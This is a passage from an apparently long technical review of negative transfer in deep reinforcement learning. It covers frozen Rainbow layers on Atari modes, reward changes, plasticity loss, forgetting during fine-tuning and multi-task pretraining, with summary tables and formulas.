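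This matters for the common practice of replacing only the last layer of a DQN. On default Catch, a new last layer on frozen features was enough because the task, and so the correct Q-values, had not changed. When the reward changes, the new linear layer must compute new Q-values from features that the old linear layer used to compute the old ones. Tyo and Lipton noticed a related pattern on Atari, where freezing fewer layers reduced negative transfer but slowed training slightly.

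### Training on more than one reward

Learning Q-values for five extra goals was the most helpful auxiliary task for ReLU networks, and it changed their average transfer from negative to positive. A representation used for six goals can't merge cells just because they are equally far from one goal.

But no auxiliary task helped ReLU networks with the distant goals, not even training on the five imaginary goals, which lay in all four corners and the centre. For FTA networks, the imaginary goals made the representation worse. Predicting which features the agent would meet later was among the best auxiliary tasks for FTA and among the worst for ReLU. Predicting the next reward and reconstructing the image were generally of little use to either.

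Freezing the earlier layers makes this a severe test, because an agent trained from scratch can adjust every layer to the new goal and the transferred agent cannot. Wang and colleagues chose it because they thought that if a network must relearn its representation to outperform one trained from scratch, one may doubt whether it learned a representation at all. That is perhaps too strict, since a starting point that needs some adjustment can still save a lot of training time. A ReLU network might well recover the missing distinctions if its earlier layers could change, but the study did not test fine-tuning.

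### Frozen Rainbow layers on Atari modes

Wang and colleagues then repeated the procedure with Rainbow on Freeway, Space Invaders and Breakout. They trained the agent for 200 million frames on the default mode, then froze its three convolutional layers and trained new fully connected layers for 10 million frames on each of several other modes, with 15 runs per result. They compared it with an agent trained from scratch and with a control that had the same architecture but random weights in the frozen convolutional layers.

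Starting from the pretrained layers generally worked better than training from scratch, including on Freeway modes with trucks and much heavier traffic. With random layers in their place, the agent generally failed to learn, so the new fully connected layers were not enough without the features learned in the default mode.

This helps answer whether the gains that Rusu and colleagues reported came from a good representation or from better play at the start, which they left open. Here the layers that choose actions began with random weights, which removed the head start. Good features are therefore enough for positive transfer between modes, though better early play may also have contributed in the earlier study.

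Wang and colleagues also measured how sharply values changed across the representation, by dividing the difference in value between two states by the distance between their representations. A small average ratio suggests that values are easy to compute from the representation. The ratio was 0.029 for trained layers and 4.178 for random ones in Freeway, 0.228 and 6.908 in Space Invaders, and 0.229 and 6.034 in Breakout. The comparison is somewhat crude, because features that merely grew larger in training would also lower the ratio.

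The Atari results look more favourable to ordinary ReLU networks than the maze results do, but the two tests froze different layers. In the maze, the frozen part included a fully connected layer that compressed everything into a few dozen numbers. On Atari, Wang and colleagues froze only the convolutional layers, which output 3,136 features, and retrained everything after them. Specialisation to the old task may be concentrated in the layers they replaced. The game modes also mostly keep the same reward, so the experiment doesn't directly test transfer to a new one.

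### Changed rewards in Atari games

Very few studies in the DQN family seem to change only the reward of an Atari game, and most of those that do are not about negative transfer. DQN's reward clipping may partly explain this, since it cancels many changes to a game's scoring unless researchers turn it off.

Two such studies use Pong. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had two DQNs play each other and varied the reward each received when the ball went past a paddle. Under competitive rewards the agents learned to score, and under collaborative ones they learned to keep the ball in play as long as possible. Changing only the reward can thus produce quite different behaviour in the same game. Both behaviours require returning the ball but conflict in where to send it, so moving a trained agent from one reward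 scheme to the other would be a good test of transfer.

In *AdaRL*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) made Pong's reward depend on d, the distance from the paddle's centre to the point where the ball hits it. They used two sets of rewards, and the versions within each set differed in α. One set used αd/L, where L is half the paddle's length, so the reward is zero at the centre and α at the tip. The other used αL/(d + 3L), which falls only from α/3 at the centre to α/4 at the tip. If nothing else in the game earns or loses points, a larger positive α multiplies every Q-value by the same factor and leaves the best policy unchanged, so this is a mild form of agreeing reward.

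Their method trains one Double DQN policy on several versions, with a few numbers describing how each version differs. For a new version, it estimates those numbers from a small sample of play and leaves the policy's weights unchanged, so it isn't fine-tuning either.

Other researchers build the separation between reward and dynamics into the agent. *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning* (2018) trains a separate module for each, and its tests include changing the reward while keeping the dynamics fixed. Rusu and colleagues cite successor features as an example of transfer between tasks that differ only in reward. Successor features predict the discounted sum of the features of the states an agent will visit. If the reward is a weighted sum of those state features, applying the new reward's weights to the successor features immediately gives the old policy's value under the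 new reward.

Separating the reward from the rest of the agent's knowledge removes the misleading values but doesn't supply the new behaviour. In the corridor, the old policy always heads right from the middle cell and never enters cell 1, so its successor features would give both moves from the middle a value of zero for the new goal. The agent would no longer go the wrong way, but it would be no better than an untrained agent at choosing the right one.

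One way to avoid this is to learn varied behaviour before training on any particular goal. *APS* (2021) describes agents that first explored Atari games without seeing the score, using successor features and a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. They then trained on the real score for 100,000 steps. The method builds on DrQ, a relative of DQN designed to learn from little data. Across 26 games, pretraining gave a 106% relative improvement over DrQ alone.

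This is the closest Atari result to a pure change of reward, since the game stays the same. Transfer was strongly positive, but the 100,000 steps exclude the time spent exploring, so the result shows that pretraining provides a better starting point, not that it saves frames overall. The designers also chose the first reward because it would suit almost any later goal. Training an agent on a game's own score and then rewarding it for something that conflicts with that score would be a much harder test.

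## Length of source training and the loss of the ability to learn

A trained network can be a bad starting point for reasons unrelated to the reward it learned from. It may have trained for so long that it no longer learns well, or fine-tuning may erase its skills before they can help. Either problem could cause negative transfer between two tasks with the same reward.

### 10 million and 200 million source steps

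In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung moved DQN, QR-DQN and PPO agents between Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders. Each agent trained on one game for 10 million steps, then received a new head with random weights and trained on another game. Each entry below gives the score of the baseline trained from scratch, followed by the transferred agent's score. Scores are averaged over the last 200 episodes, with three seeds per result.

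| Transfer | DQN | QR-DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong to Breakout | 4.15 → 4.90 | 4.34 → 4.87 | 5.13 → 4.73 |
| Space Invaders to Breakout | 4.15 → 5.45 | 4.34 → 4.73 | 5.13 → 5.06 |
| Breakout to Pong | 11.78 → 12.69 | 13.18 → 13.33 | 2.12 → −1.67 |
| Space Invaders to Pong | 11.78 → 5.89 | 13.18 → 11.79 | 2.12 → −2.05 |
| Breakout to Space Invaders | 19.27 → 19.29 | 21.65 → 22.49 | 15.72 → 15.17 |
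| Pong to Space Invaders | 19.27 → 20.17 | 21.65 → 20.15 | 15.72 → 16.82 |

The paper prints 4.15 where the table has 22.49, but also lists a gain of 0.84 for that pair. The 4.15 looks like a copying error, since it is DQN's baseline on Breakout. The scores are far lower than usual for these games, probably because they count clipped rewards. Each run lasted 20 million steps. If that includes source training, the transferred agents had half as much practice on the target game as the baseline.

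For DQN, only two of the six differences are larger than the variation between runs: the gain from Space Invaders to Breakout and the loss from Space Invaders to Pong. Halvagal and colleagues suggest that symmetry explains both. DQN tends to represent mirror-image situations alike, and Breakout and Space Invaders are symmetric from left to right, while Pong is symmetric from top to bottom. But this doesn't explain why DQN lost nothing when it moved from Breakout to Pong.

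When the source agents had trained for 200 million steps instead of 10 million, many transfers became neutral or negative. Halvagal and colleagues suspect *plasticity loss*, a decline in the network's ability to learn from new data, but they did not test this by measuring that ability or trying to restore it. The comparison also used only one seed, and the long-trained networks seem to have been ready-made checkpoints from a software library, so they may differ from the others in more than training time.

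Long training does not always have this effect, since the Rainbow agents of Rusu and colleagues usually transferred well after 200 million frames.

### How a network loses plasticity

A DQN's targets keep changing during training, because they include the network's own estimates and because its changing policy produces different data. Fitting one set of targets after another can leave the network less able to learn. Researchers have linked three changes inside the network to this decline.

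The first is that units become inactive. A ReLU unit with inputs x, weights u and a constant b outputs

h = max(0, u·x + b)

If u·x + b is negative, the unit's output is zero and small changes to u don't affect it, so gradient descent does not change u. A large update can make the sum negative for every screen in the game. The unit then keeps outputting zero, however large the network's errors are, unless earlier layers change its inputs enough to make the sum positive again for some screens.

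Weights can also grow, and the same learning rate then has less effect on what the network computes. A step of 0.001 changes a weight of 0.1 by 1%, but a weight of 10 by only 0.01%.

Finally, the features can collapse into a few dimensions. In the extreme case, all the numbers in the representation rise and fall together, so that φ(s) = c(s)v, where v is a fixed list of numbers and c(s) is a single number for each state. A linear value head can then compute only

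Q(s, a) = w · φ(s) = c(s)(w · v)

The *rank* of the features is the number of independent directions in them. When the rank is one, the Q-values for every action are multiples of the same function c(s). A new head can change the multiples, but it can't represent a task whose values vary across states in a different way from c(s).

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that these changes don't always occur together. They are also unreliable measures of plasticity. Reviewing earlier work, *Reset & Distill* (Ahn, Hyeon et al., 2024) notes that rank was only weakly linked to plasticity loss when rewards were sparse, and that inactive units mattered only in fully connected networks. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) offers a theory with two causal mechanisms, but later that year *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement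 Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia et al., 2026) still described the causes as not clearly identified.

A more direct test is to train a copy of the network on random labels and see how well it fits them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (Nikishin, Oh and colleagues, 2023) introduced another, *plasticity injection*, which makes the network more plastic without changing its current predictions or the number of trainable weights. If the agent's score then rises, its network had been losing plasticity. The study's agents had stopped improving in some Atari games because of this loss, so a network can lose plasticity without any change of game.

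The most drastic remedy is a *reset*, which replaces some or all of the weights with random ones. The agent then relearns from its replay buffer and from new play. An L2 penalty acts more gently, by shrinking every weight slightly at each step:

w ← (1 − αλ)w − αg

Here α is the step size, λ sets the strength of the penalty and g is the gradient of the ordinary error. A weight stays large only if g keeps offsetting the penalty. Limits on weights or feature rank prevent unbounded growth and collapsed representations, according to *Plasticine* (2025), a benchmark of methods for preserving plasticity.

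Plasticity loss can happen quickly. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) found it most pronounced early in training on simulated control tasks with noisy observations and actions. An agent can also overfit to its first few experiences, which is called *primacy bias*. The economics survey cites an experiment in which excessive updates during the first 100 steps harmed an agent for hundreds of thousands of later steps. An emptied replay buffer, one possible cause of the losses in Catch, could harm an agent in the same way.

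### Rainbow on repeating sequences of games

Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) provide the most extensive evidence for the DQN family in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained one Rainbow agent on five Atari games in turn, for 20 million frames each, and then repeated the cycle. The agent kept its weights and replay buffer at every switch. Some experiments ran for 2 billion frames, which took 50 days. Most results are averages of five runs.

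Rainbow played fairly well on its first visit to each game. On later visits it learned more slowly and usually finished with a lower score, and in some games it eventually stopped improving. The pattern was similar with ten games, with 10 or 50 million frames per visit, and with DQN instead of Rainbow.

Forgetting alone can't explain this, because an agent that forgot everything but could still learn would return to its first-visit score each time. (Abbas and colleagues drew this comparison by repeating the first-visit learning curve and did not actually run an agent with resets.)

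They then examined the network while it played Alien. By its tenth visit to the game, the weights changed only 20% as much as on the first, even though the prediction errors were large. The gradients had almost vanished, and fewer than 1% of the units were active. The collapse was in the hidden layers between the convolutional layers and the outputs. The convolutional units remained active, but their weights could hardly change because error signals reach them only through the collapsed layers.

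The weights of an agent that played only Alien still changed 75% as much at the same point as at the start. This suggests that training on a single game does much less damage than switching between games. However, by then the switching agent had played more than 900 million frames in total and the Alien agent about 190 million, so some of the difference may come from the length of training.

Abbas and colleagues largely prevented the decline by replacing the network's activation function with a *concatenated ReLU* (CReLU), which turns an input x into two outputs, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). One of the outputs is active unless the input is zero. An input of −3, for example, gives 0 and 3. With CReLU, Rainbow maintained or improved its score on repeated visits to all five games. Networks with and without CReLU performed about equally well when trained on one game for 100 million frames, so the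 advantage on repeated visits came from preserving plasticity. The CReLU agent still forgot each game and had to relearn it.

The researchers also cycled Rainbow through the modes of a single game. In Breakout, scores fell over successive visits, and the sharpest drops were mostly in modes that let the player steer or catch the ball. In Freeway, the agent recovered faster and scored higher on return visits. In Space Invaders, it kept playing well in all but one mode. Repeated switches between modes can therefore cause plasticity loss, but don't always.

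The ten-mode Breakout experiment is weaker evidence about a single transfer, because the agent did not return to a mode until it had played nine others for 20 million frames each. The agents in the 2018 study by Farebrother and colleagues trained on one mode for 50 million frames and switched once. Plasticity loss could have contributed to their negative transfer, but only if it developed much faster than in the experiments of Abbas and colleagues.

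Some agents may transfer well after long training partly because the damaged layers are replaced. After 200 million frames, Wang and colleagues replaced everything above Rainbow's convolutional layers, including any hidden layers that had collapsed. Replacing only the output layer would have left those hidden layers in place. Rusu and colleagues replaced nothing and still mostly saw gains, so their source agents can't have lost much plasticity.

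### Harm that depends on the previous task

If a network has lost its general ability to learn, it should struggle with almost any new task. Ahn and colleagues found a case where this did not happen, using Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They tested PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which are both outside the DQN family, though SAC does learn Q-values alongside a separate policy.

Both algorithms could learn to push an object around a wall or close a window within 3 million steps from scratch. After 3 million steps on another task, sweeping an object into a hole, neither could learn to push the object around the wall. Yet both did much better on the third task in the sequence, closing the window. (The window task might simply be easy enough for an impaired network.)

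The usual indicators disagreed about what had gone wrong on the second task. Many inactive units and a low feature rank suggested plasticity loss, but the weights were still changing a lot. Ahn and colleagues tried four remedies:

- resetting only the inactive units;
- preserving the rank of the features;
- using CReLU;
- keeping the distribution of weights close to that of a new network.

All four still left success on the second task well below the level reached from scratch.

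In another 780 runs with pairs of tasks, the severity of negative transfer varied with both tasks, their order and the algorithm. On a long sequence of tasks chosen for severe negative transfer, SAC's success rate after fine-tuning averaged 0.50 lower than when it was trained from scratch. Resetting the whole network before each task reduced this gap to 0.04.

A full reset removes both damaged weights and misleading knowledge, so its success doesn't show which of them caused the harm. In a more informative variation, Ahn and colleagues gave a newly reset SAC agent the old network's features as extra inputs, and it again struggled with the second task. The agent's own weights were fresh, so the old features themselves seem to have been harmful. But the experiment used a single sequence of three tasks that differ in dynamics as well as reward, so it can't show that the features were tied to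 the old reward in particular.

### Regularization and trainability

Farebrother and colleagues also found that DQNs trained with regularization were better starting points for new game modes than DQNs trained without it. They proposed that regularization had made the features more general. Another possible explanation is that regularization reduced plasticity loss. An L2 penalty keeps weights from growing, which may have left the network easier to retrain without making its features any more general.

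Zero-shot scores can help separate the two explanations, because an agent that doesn't train on the target task can't benefit from being easier to retrain. If regularization improves the zero-shot score, it must have changed what the agent learned from the source task. Even if that improvement is small, regularization could still help more during fine-tuning by making the agent easier to retrain.

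Another test would be to freeze the regularized and unregularized representations and train the same new value head on each. An advantage from more general features should remain when the representations are frozen, while an advantage from trainability should appear only when those layers can change. Plasticity injection could also help separate the two explanations. If it made the unregularized agent fine-tune as well as the regularized one, more general features would be unnecessary to explain the difference.

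### Q-values for the wrong policy

A pretrained network can also fail to help when the task stays the same and the network can still learn. In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (July 2026), Dong, Polonsky and colleagues compared pairs of agents on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as lifting a block and arranging cubes. Both agents in each pair started with the same policy, learned by imitating successful demonstrations. One also started with a Q-function pretrained on the demonstrations, and the other with a Q-function with random weights.

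Pretraining gave little or no benefit, and on several tasks it made learning worse. Any early lead it gave disappeared during fine-tuning. The results, from three seeds, were similar with a second algorithm and with 20 updates per step of experience.

Dong and colleagues blame the problem on Q-values that describe the old policy. Even when that policy succeeded almost every time, its Q-function ranked some pairs of actions differently from Q-functions trained by reinforcement learning. They tried three ways to improve the pretrained Q-values without new experience, and none helped.

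Filling the replay buffer with play from several policies did improve performance, by 26% on average over ordinary Q-function pretraining. A single policy does nearly the same thing whenever it reaches a given state, so Q-values trained on its behaviour barely distinguish between the available actions. A DQN may have a milder version of this problem late in source training, when it rarely explores and its replay buffer holds only recent play.

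The comparison with DQN has limits. Three of the six tasks had only ten demonstrations for pretraining. The agent with a random Q-function also had the demonstrations in its replay buffer, so it could quickly learn much of what the pretrained Q-function had already learned. Both agents also kept their pretrained policy. A DQN has no separate policy, so discarding its Q-values also removes its ability to play.

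### Skills lost before they are needed

Plasticity loss makes a network change too little, but fine-tuning can also fail because the network changes too much. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał et al., 2024) divides the states of a target task into CLOSE states, which are near the start, and FAR states, which the agent can reach only by getting through the CLOSE ones. A pretrained agent may already play well in the FAR states but badly in the CLOSE ones.

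Early in fine-tuning, almost all the agent's new data come from the CLOSE states. The network uses the same weights for all states, so learning there also changes its behaviour in the FAR states. The agent isn't visiting the FAR states, so it gets no error signal there to correct the damage. By the time it reaches them, it may have lost the skill it gained in pretraining.

Wołczyk and colleagues demonstrated this on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms full of traps. They trained a PPO agent only on the part of the game from Room 7 onwards, then fine-tuned it on the whole game. The agent took about 20 million steps to reach Room 7, and its success rate there fell considerably in the meantime. The rate began to recover once the agent started visiting the room again, but never returned to its original level.

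They found the same problem when using SAC on a four-stage robot task. The pretrained policy could complete the last two stages but not the first two. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, its success rate on the last stage had fallen to zero. It later relearned the stage with a different solution, and overall it did no better than an agent trained from scratch.

The remedy was to make the agent practise its old skills. During fine-tuning, Wołczyk and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the pretrained policy's actions on a saved set of old states. The robot then completed all four stages 80% of the time. Keeping old experience in the replay buffer also helped. A third method penalised changes to the weights that mattered most to the old policy:

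penalty = Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ* − θᵢ)²

The old weights are θᵢ*, the current ones are θᵢ, and Fᵢ estimates how important each weight is. Unlike an ordinary L2 penalty, which pulls weights towards zero, this one pulls them towards their old values. It could therefore worsen negative transfer if the old policy is wrong for the new task.

These experiments did not use DQNs, but the same thing could happen when a DQN moves to a new Atari mode. A Breakout agent that suddenly plays badly will see mostly full walls of bricks, and it could lose its skill at hitting the last few bricks before it needs that skill again. Wołczyk and colleagues point out that even a slight change of reward can start this process if it makes the agent fail early and so keeps it from reaching later states. The lost skill might still have been useful under the new reward.

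Forgetting can explain why the benefit of pretraining disappears, but it doesn't as easily explain why a fine-tuned agent would finish with a lower score than one trained from scratch. In the robot task, the two agents ended up level. A lower score would probably need another cause, such as plasticity loss or a lack of exploration.

### How to separate the causes

If dependence on the old reward causes negative transfer, then negative transfer should occur when only the reward changes, and should not occur when the same procedure is run with the reward unchanged. The other causes can all harm transfer even when the reward stays the same.

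| Possible cause | What it predicts | Experiment to separate it from dependence on the old reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plasticity loss | Slow learning on most new tasks, often worse after longer source training | Save one agent after 10, 50 and 200 million frames, fine-tune each copy with the old and a new reward, and repeat with plasticity injection |
| Forgetting in unvisited states | Skill in later parts of the game falls while the agent is relearning the start | Keep the reward, change only the start of the game, and compare fine-tuning with and without old experience in the replay buffer |
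| Q-values for the wrong policy | Little benefit from pretrained Q-values even on the same task | Keep the task and reward, and pretrain Q-values on the play of either one policy or several |
| A random value head on trained features | Damage when every layer trains at once, even on the source task | On the source task, train the new head alone before unfreezing the other layers |
| Unfamiliar visuals | Poor play and slow learning after a change of colours or shapes | Change only the picture, then translate it back for the same agent |
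| Poor early experience | Failure when the old behaviour rarely finds reward | Keep the old weights but fill the replay buffer with another agent's successful play, under both the old and a new reward |
| Regularization preserves trainability, not more general features | Regularized agents fine-tune better but have no advantage when frozen | Compare frozen and trainable layers from regularized and unregularized agents, with the reward unchanged |

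## Pretraining on many games and training through a sequence of modes

Most of the agents that transferred badly had been trained on a single source task. A network trained on only one version of Freeway can rely on any regularity in that version, including ones that disappear in the next mode. Training on many games or variants should make such shortcuts less useful. If negative transfer comes mainly from training on one source task, it should shrink as the number of source tasks grows.

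Pretraining on many tasks has worked well for new variants of familiar games, but much less reliably for new games.

### Forty games and three unseen variants

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes*, trained one network on the default versions of 40 Atari games, then fine-tuned it on variants of three of them. The pretraining was offline, meaning the network learned from recordings of other DQN agents without playing the games itself. The full recordings contain 50 million transitions per game, or 2 billion in all. A smaller dataset, made up of the first 20% of each recording, contains 400 million.

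Learning from recordings creates a problem that an ordinary DQN doesn't have. If the network overestimates an action that the recorded agent never took, no new experience will correct the error, and the maximum in the Q-learning target tends to select exactly such overestimates. Kumar and colleagues used *conservative Q-learning*, which adds a penalty to the usual error:

penalty = λ · average of [ log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

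Here a is the recorded action, the sum runs over all actions a′, and λ is 0.05. Suppose there are two actions, and the network gives the recorded one a value of 1 and the other a value of 3. The bracket is then log(e¹ + e³) − 1, or about 2.13. Swapping the two values reduces it to 0.13. The penalty therefore pushes the values of unrecorded actions down relative to recorded ones.

For fine-tuning, Kumar and colleagues kept the pretrained visual encoder (the convolutional part of the network) and gave all the later layers random weights. They then trained on each variant for 3 million frames, using C51. The three variants come from the 2018 study by Farebrother and colleagues:

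- **Freeway, mode 1** has buses and faster traffic.
- **Hero, mode 1** starts the player at level 5 of a game about rescuing trapped miners.
- **Breakout, mode 12** hides the bricks unless the ball has recently hit one.

The pretrained network clearly outscored an identical network trained from random weights. It also outscored the 2018 study's single-game DQN, which had trained on about 16 times as many frames (50 million). Kumar and colleagues published the scores as bar charts, and each bar averages only two runs.

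The comparison with the identical network is more informative because only the starting weights differ. But 3 million frames amount to just 750,000 decisions, very little for training a network with about 80 million weights from scratch. A longer run might have narrowed the gap. The single-game DQN had a different network and a different loss function, so its lower score could have several causes. The factor of 16 also leaves out pretraining, and even the smaller set of recordings contains more than 30 times as many decisions as a 50-million-frame run.

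The pretrained agent could not play at first because its later layers were randomly initialized. Its advantage must therefore have come from the encoder, as in Wang and colleagues' frozen-layer experiments.

The experiment can't show whether the number of games mattered, because the 40 source games included the default versions of Freeway, Hero and Breakout, and no network was pretrained on just one of them. Rusu and colleagues found mostly positive transfer from a single source to game variants, so the other 39 games may have contributed little.

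### Changes to the network and the loss

The pretrained agent differed from an ordinary DQN in several other ways, including its encoder, which was based on ResNet-101, a 101-layer network designed for image recognition. Kumar and colleagues tested four of their design choices by removing each in turn. The scores below are medians across games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player.

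| Design choice | Source games | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C51 instead of squared error | 40 | 59.5% | 98.9% |
| Learned weights for each screen position | 40 | 54.9% | 98.9% |
| Conservative penalty | 40 | 11.1% | 98.9% |
| Feature normalization | 6 | 80.4% | 98.0% |

The researchers were surprised that C51 helped, because it does about as well as squared error when an agent learns one game. They suggest that Q-values span different ranges in different games even after reward clipping, so some games dominate the updates. Feature normalization divides the representation by its length, which stops its values from growing during training. Growing weights are one suspected cause of plasticity loss, so normalization might also help with fine-tuning.

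A larger network was not enough by itself. With another standard design, taken from the IMPALA algorithm, scores fell as the network grew.

These tests all measured play on the source games, not fine-tuning. The network trained from scratch had the same design, so the design alone can't explain the pretrained network's lead, though it may have been necessary for learning a good encoder. Nobody has shown that a small DQN pretrained on the same 40 games with squared error would transfer equally well.

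Kumar and colleagues also tried a *masked autoencoder*, an encoder that learns without rewards by filling in hidden parts of images. It was trained on images from the same games but did poorly on the variants. This may be because learning from rewards produced more useful features, or because the autoencoder's weights stayed frozen during fine-tuning, which could have hurt it however it had been trained.

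### More variants of one game

In *Investigating Multi-Task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Taiga, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of variety more directly by pretraining an agent on several variants of one game and fine-tuning it on variants it had never seen. They kept the total amount of pretraining data fixed, so agents pretrained on more variants had less practice on each, but these agents still generalized better.

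This advantage could persist after 200 million frames of fine-tuning. An earlier version of the paper claimed that it could even grow during fine-tuning. A head start in playing skill should normally fade over such a long run, so a lasting advantage suggests a better representation, which is also Taiga and colleagues' interpretation. The result also helps address the concern that short fine-tuning runs exaggerate the benefit of pretraining.

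The agent used IMPALA rather than DQN. IMPALA is an actor-critic algorithm that, like A3C, learns action probabilities and state values. The comparison is also between agents pretrained on more and fewer sources, so it doesn't by itself show that either beats training from scratch.

Taiga and colleagues found that larger networks became critical as the number of source variants increased. Each added variant is another task to fit into the same weights, and the usual DQN network is small. Repeating the 2018 experiment with ten source modes and the original network might therefore show little benefit, even if training on a variety of modes is the right remedy.

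### New games

In *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) found little benefit from pretraining Rainbow, a member of the DQN family, on multiple Atari games. They trained it on up to ten games at once, then fine-tuned all its weights on five others: Pong, Assault, Battle Zone, Ms. Pacman and Beam Rider. Each result came from ten runs of 100,000 steps. Training from scratch was competitive on all five games.

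They also tried Reptile, a method that looks for starting weights that a few updates can adapt to any of the source tasks. After pretraining on ten games, the Reptile agent clearly beat the scratch agent on Assault but did worse than it on Ms. Pacman and Beam Rider. Negative transfer therefore still occurred on some games, even with Reptile and ten source games.

Unused actions may have held the pretrained agents back. Atari games use different numbers of actions, so the pretrained networks had 18 outputs for every game, and the outputs a game didn't use did nothing. The agents trained from scratch had only the actions their game uses. Pong uses six, including one that does nothing. An agent choosing at random among 18 outputs would therefore do nothing 72% of the time (13 in 18), compared with 17% for one choosing among six. This slows early exploration, and 100,000 steps leave little time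 to catch up.

An older example is *Actor-Mimic* (2015), in which Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov trained one network to imitate expert DQNs on several games, then trained it on new ones. Pretraining sped up learning on some of the new games but slowed it on Robotank, a first-person tank game that looks quite unlike the others.

Kumar and colleagues had mixed results on new games. In one test, they fine-tuned the network on recordings from five games it had never seen, using 1% of each recording, or about 500,000 transitions. The pretrained network scored 45% higher on average than one trained from scratch on the same data. But online fine-tuning on Space Invaders, one of the five games, worked poorly with every pretrained representation they tested.

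They suspect that exploration was the problem. The recordings were sampled evenly from a DQN's whole training run, so they included good play. An agent learning online has to discover good play by itself, and a pretrained encoder doesn't help it choose which actions to try, because the layers on top are random. A representation can therefore be useful for a new game and still not help much when the agent must collect its own data.

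Pretraining can help some algorithms learn new games. *On the Feasibility of Cross-Task Transfer* (2022) pretrained an agent's *world model*, which predicts what will happen after an action, on several games. Across ten games, the agent's average score after 100,000 steps was 23% higher than that of EfficientZero, a similar agent trained from scratch, and the largest gain was 71%. The short budget in the Rainbow experiment therefore can't fully explain its weak results. The algorithm probably matters too, since a world model learns the game's dynamics separately from the value of actions.

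The pretraining objective also seems to matter. *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) pretrained a ResNet-50 on 10 million transitions from 50 Atari games and tested it on similar and very different games. Some tests included fine-tuning with Rainbow for 50,000 interactions. Objectives that taught the network things useful in any game, such as identifying objects and how they change over time, improved generalization across environments.

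### Why new variants gain more reliably

Mandi and colleagues argue that adapting to a variation of a known task is inherently easier than adapting to a new task. Their results in CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, are consistent with this. They trained PPO on up to 10,000 levels and fine-tuned it on 20 new ones. Pretraining gave a clear advantage, and pretraining on more levels helped.

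The simplest reason is that the source tasks already contain most of the target task. Freeway's mode 1 still has a chicken, ten lanes and a kerb at each side, so an encoder that can locate them needs to learn relatively little about buses. An encoder trained on games other than Space Invaders may detect moving shapes well enough, but it has not been trained to distinguish the invaders' bombs from the player's shots.

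Playing many different games also doesn't force a network to learn shared features. If a single frame is always enough to identify the game, as Mandi and colleagues assume, a sufficiently large network could learn a nearly separate solution for each one. Kumar and colleagues' network even had a separate output layer for every game. Variants of one game look so similar that an update for one usually changes the network's output for the others, which makes separate solutions harder to maintain. A network might therefore learn more about an eleventh variant of Freeway from ten others than from 40 unrelated games, although no experiment has compared the two directly.

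Comparing three pretrained networks could test these explanations. One would learn from recordings of default Freeway alone, another from the other 39 games, and the third from all 40. If the Freeway-only network did as well on Freeway's mode 1 as the one pretrained on all 40 games, the extra games would be unnecessary. Pretraining on Freeway would also be unnecessary for beating training from scratch if the network pretrained on the other 39 games did so. All three should learn from the same number of transitions, because otherwise the 40-game network would have more data as well as more variety.

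### Learning one mode after another

In *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano (2024) trained agents on ten modes of Space Invaders and seven modes of Freeway, one mode at a time, for 1 million steps each. These agents used PPO, so they learned action probabilities rather than Q-values.

They measured *forward transfer*, the benefit of earlier tasks for learning a new one. First they converted each agent's play into a success rate between 0 and 1, based on whether its score in a game passed a threshold. They then compared the area A under the agent's success curve with the area B for an agent trained from scratch, both averaged over training time:

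forward transfer = (A − B) / (1 − B)

If the scratch agent's average success rate is 0.6 and the pretrained agent's is 0.9, forward transfer is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. The maximum is 1, for an agent that succeeds from the first step. Success rates are never negative, so this measure avoids the sign problem that affected the area ratio in Pong and Fishing Derby. But the same drop in success rate lowers forward transfer more when the scratch agent is good. A drop from 0.9 for the scratch agent to 0.8 for the pretrained agent gives −1, while a drop from 0.2 to 0.1 gives only −0.125.

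The table gives average forward transfer over ten runs. The Meta-World column comes from ten robot-arm tasks, repeated once and learned with SAC.

| Method | Space Invaders | Freeway | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one network throughout | 0.73 | 0.64 | −0.21 |
| ProgressiveNet | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| PackNet | 0.36 | 0.31 | −0.67 |
| CompoNet | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning from the best earlier task | 0.70 | 0.67 | −0.06 |

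Plain fine-tuning gave strongly positive transfer on both Atari games but negative transfer on the robot tasks, so training through a sequence doesn't prevent negative transfer in general. The Atari modes seem similar enough for this training to work well.

The last row uses the best available source for each mode, so it could be high even if many other pairs of modes transferred badly. The other rows are also averages, which can hide a few bad transitions.

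The short training budget probably favoured pretraining here too. Agents trained from scratch had an average success rate of 0.56 on Space Invaders and only 0.19 on Freeway, so they still had plenty to learn when training stopped. The whole Space Invaders sequence lasted 10 million steps, which may also have been too short to cause the serious plasticity loss that Abbas and colleagues found in much longer sequences.

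Fine-tuning made the agents forget earlier modes, but they could still learn new ones. At the end of the Space Invaders sequence, the fine-tuned network's average success rate across all ten modes was 0.44. When Malagón and colleagues saved a copy of the network after each mode and tested it on the mode it had just been trained on, the average was 0.99.

### Old features and old behaviour

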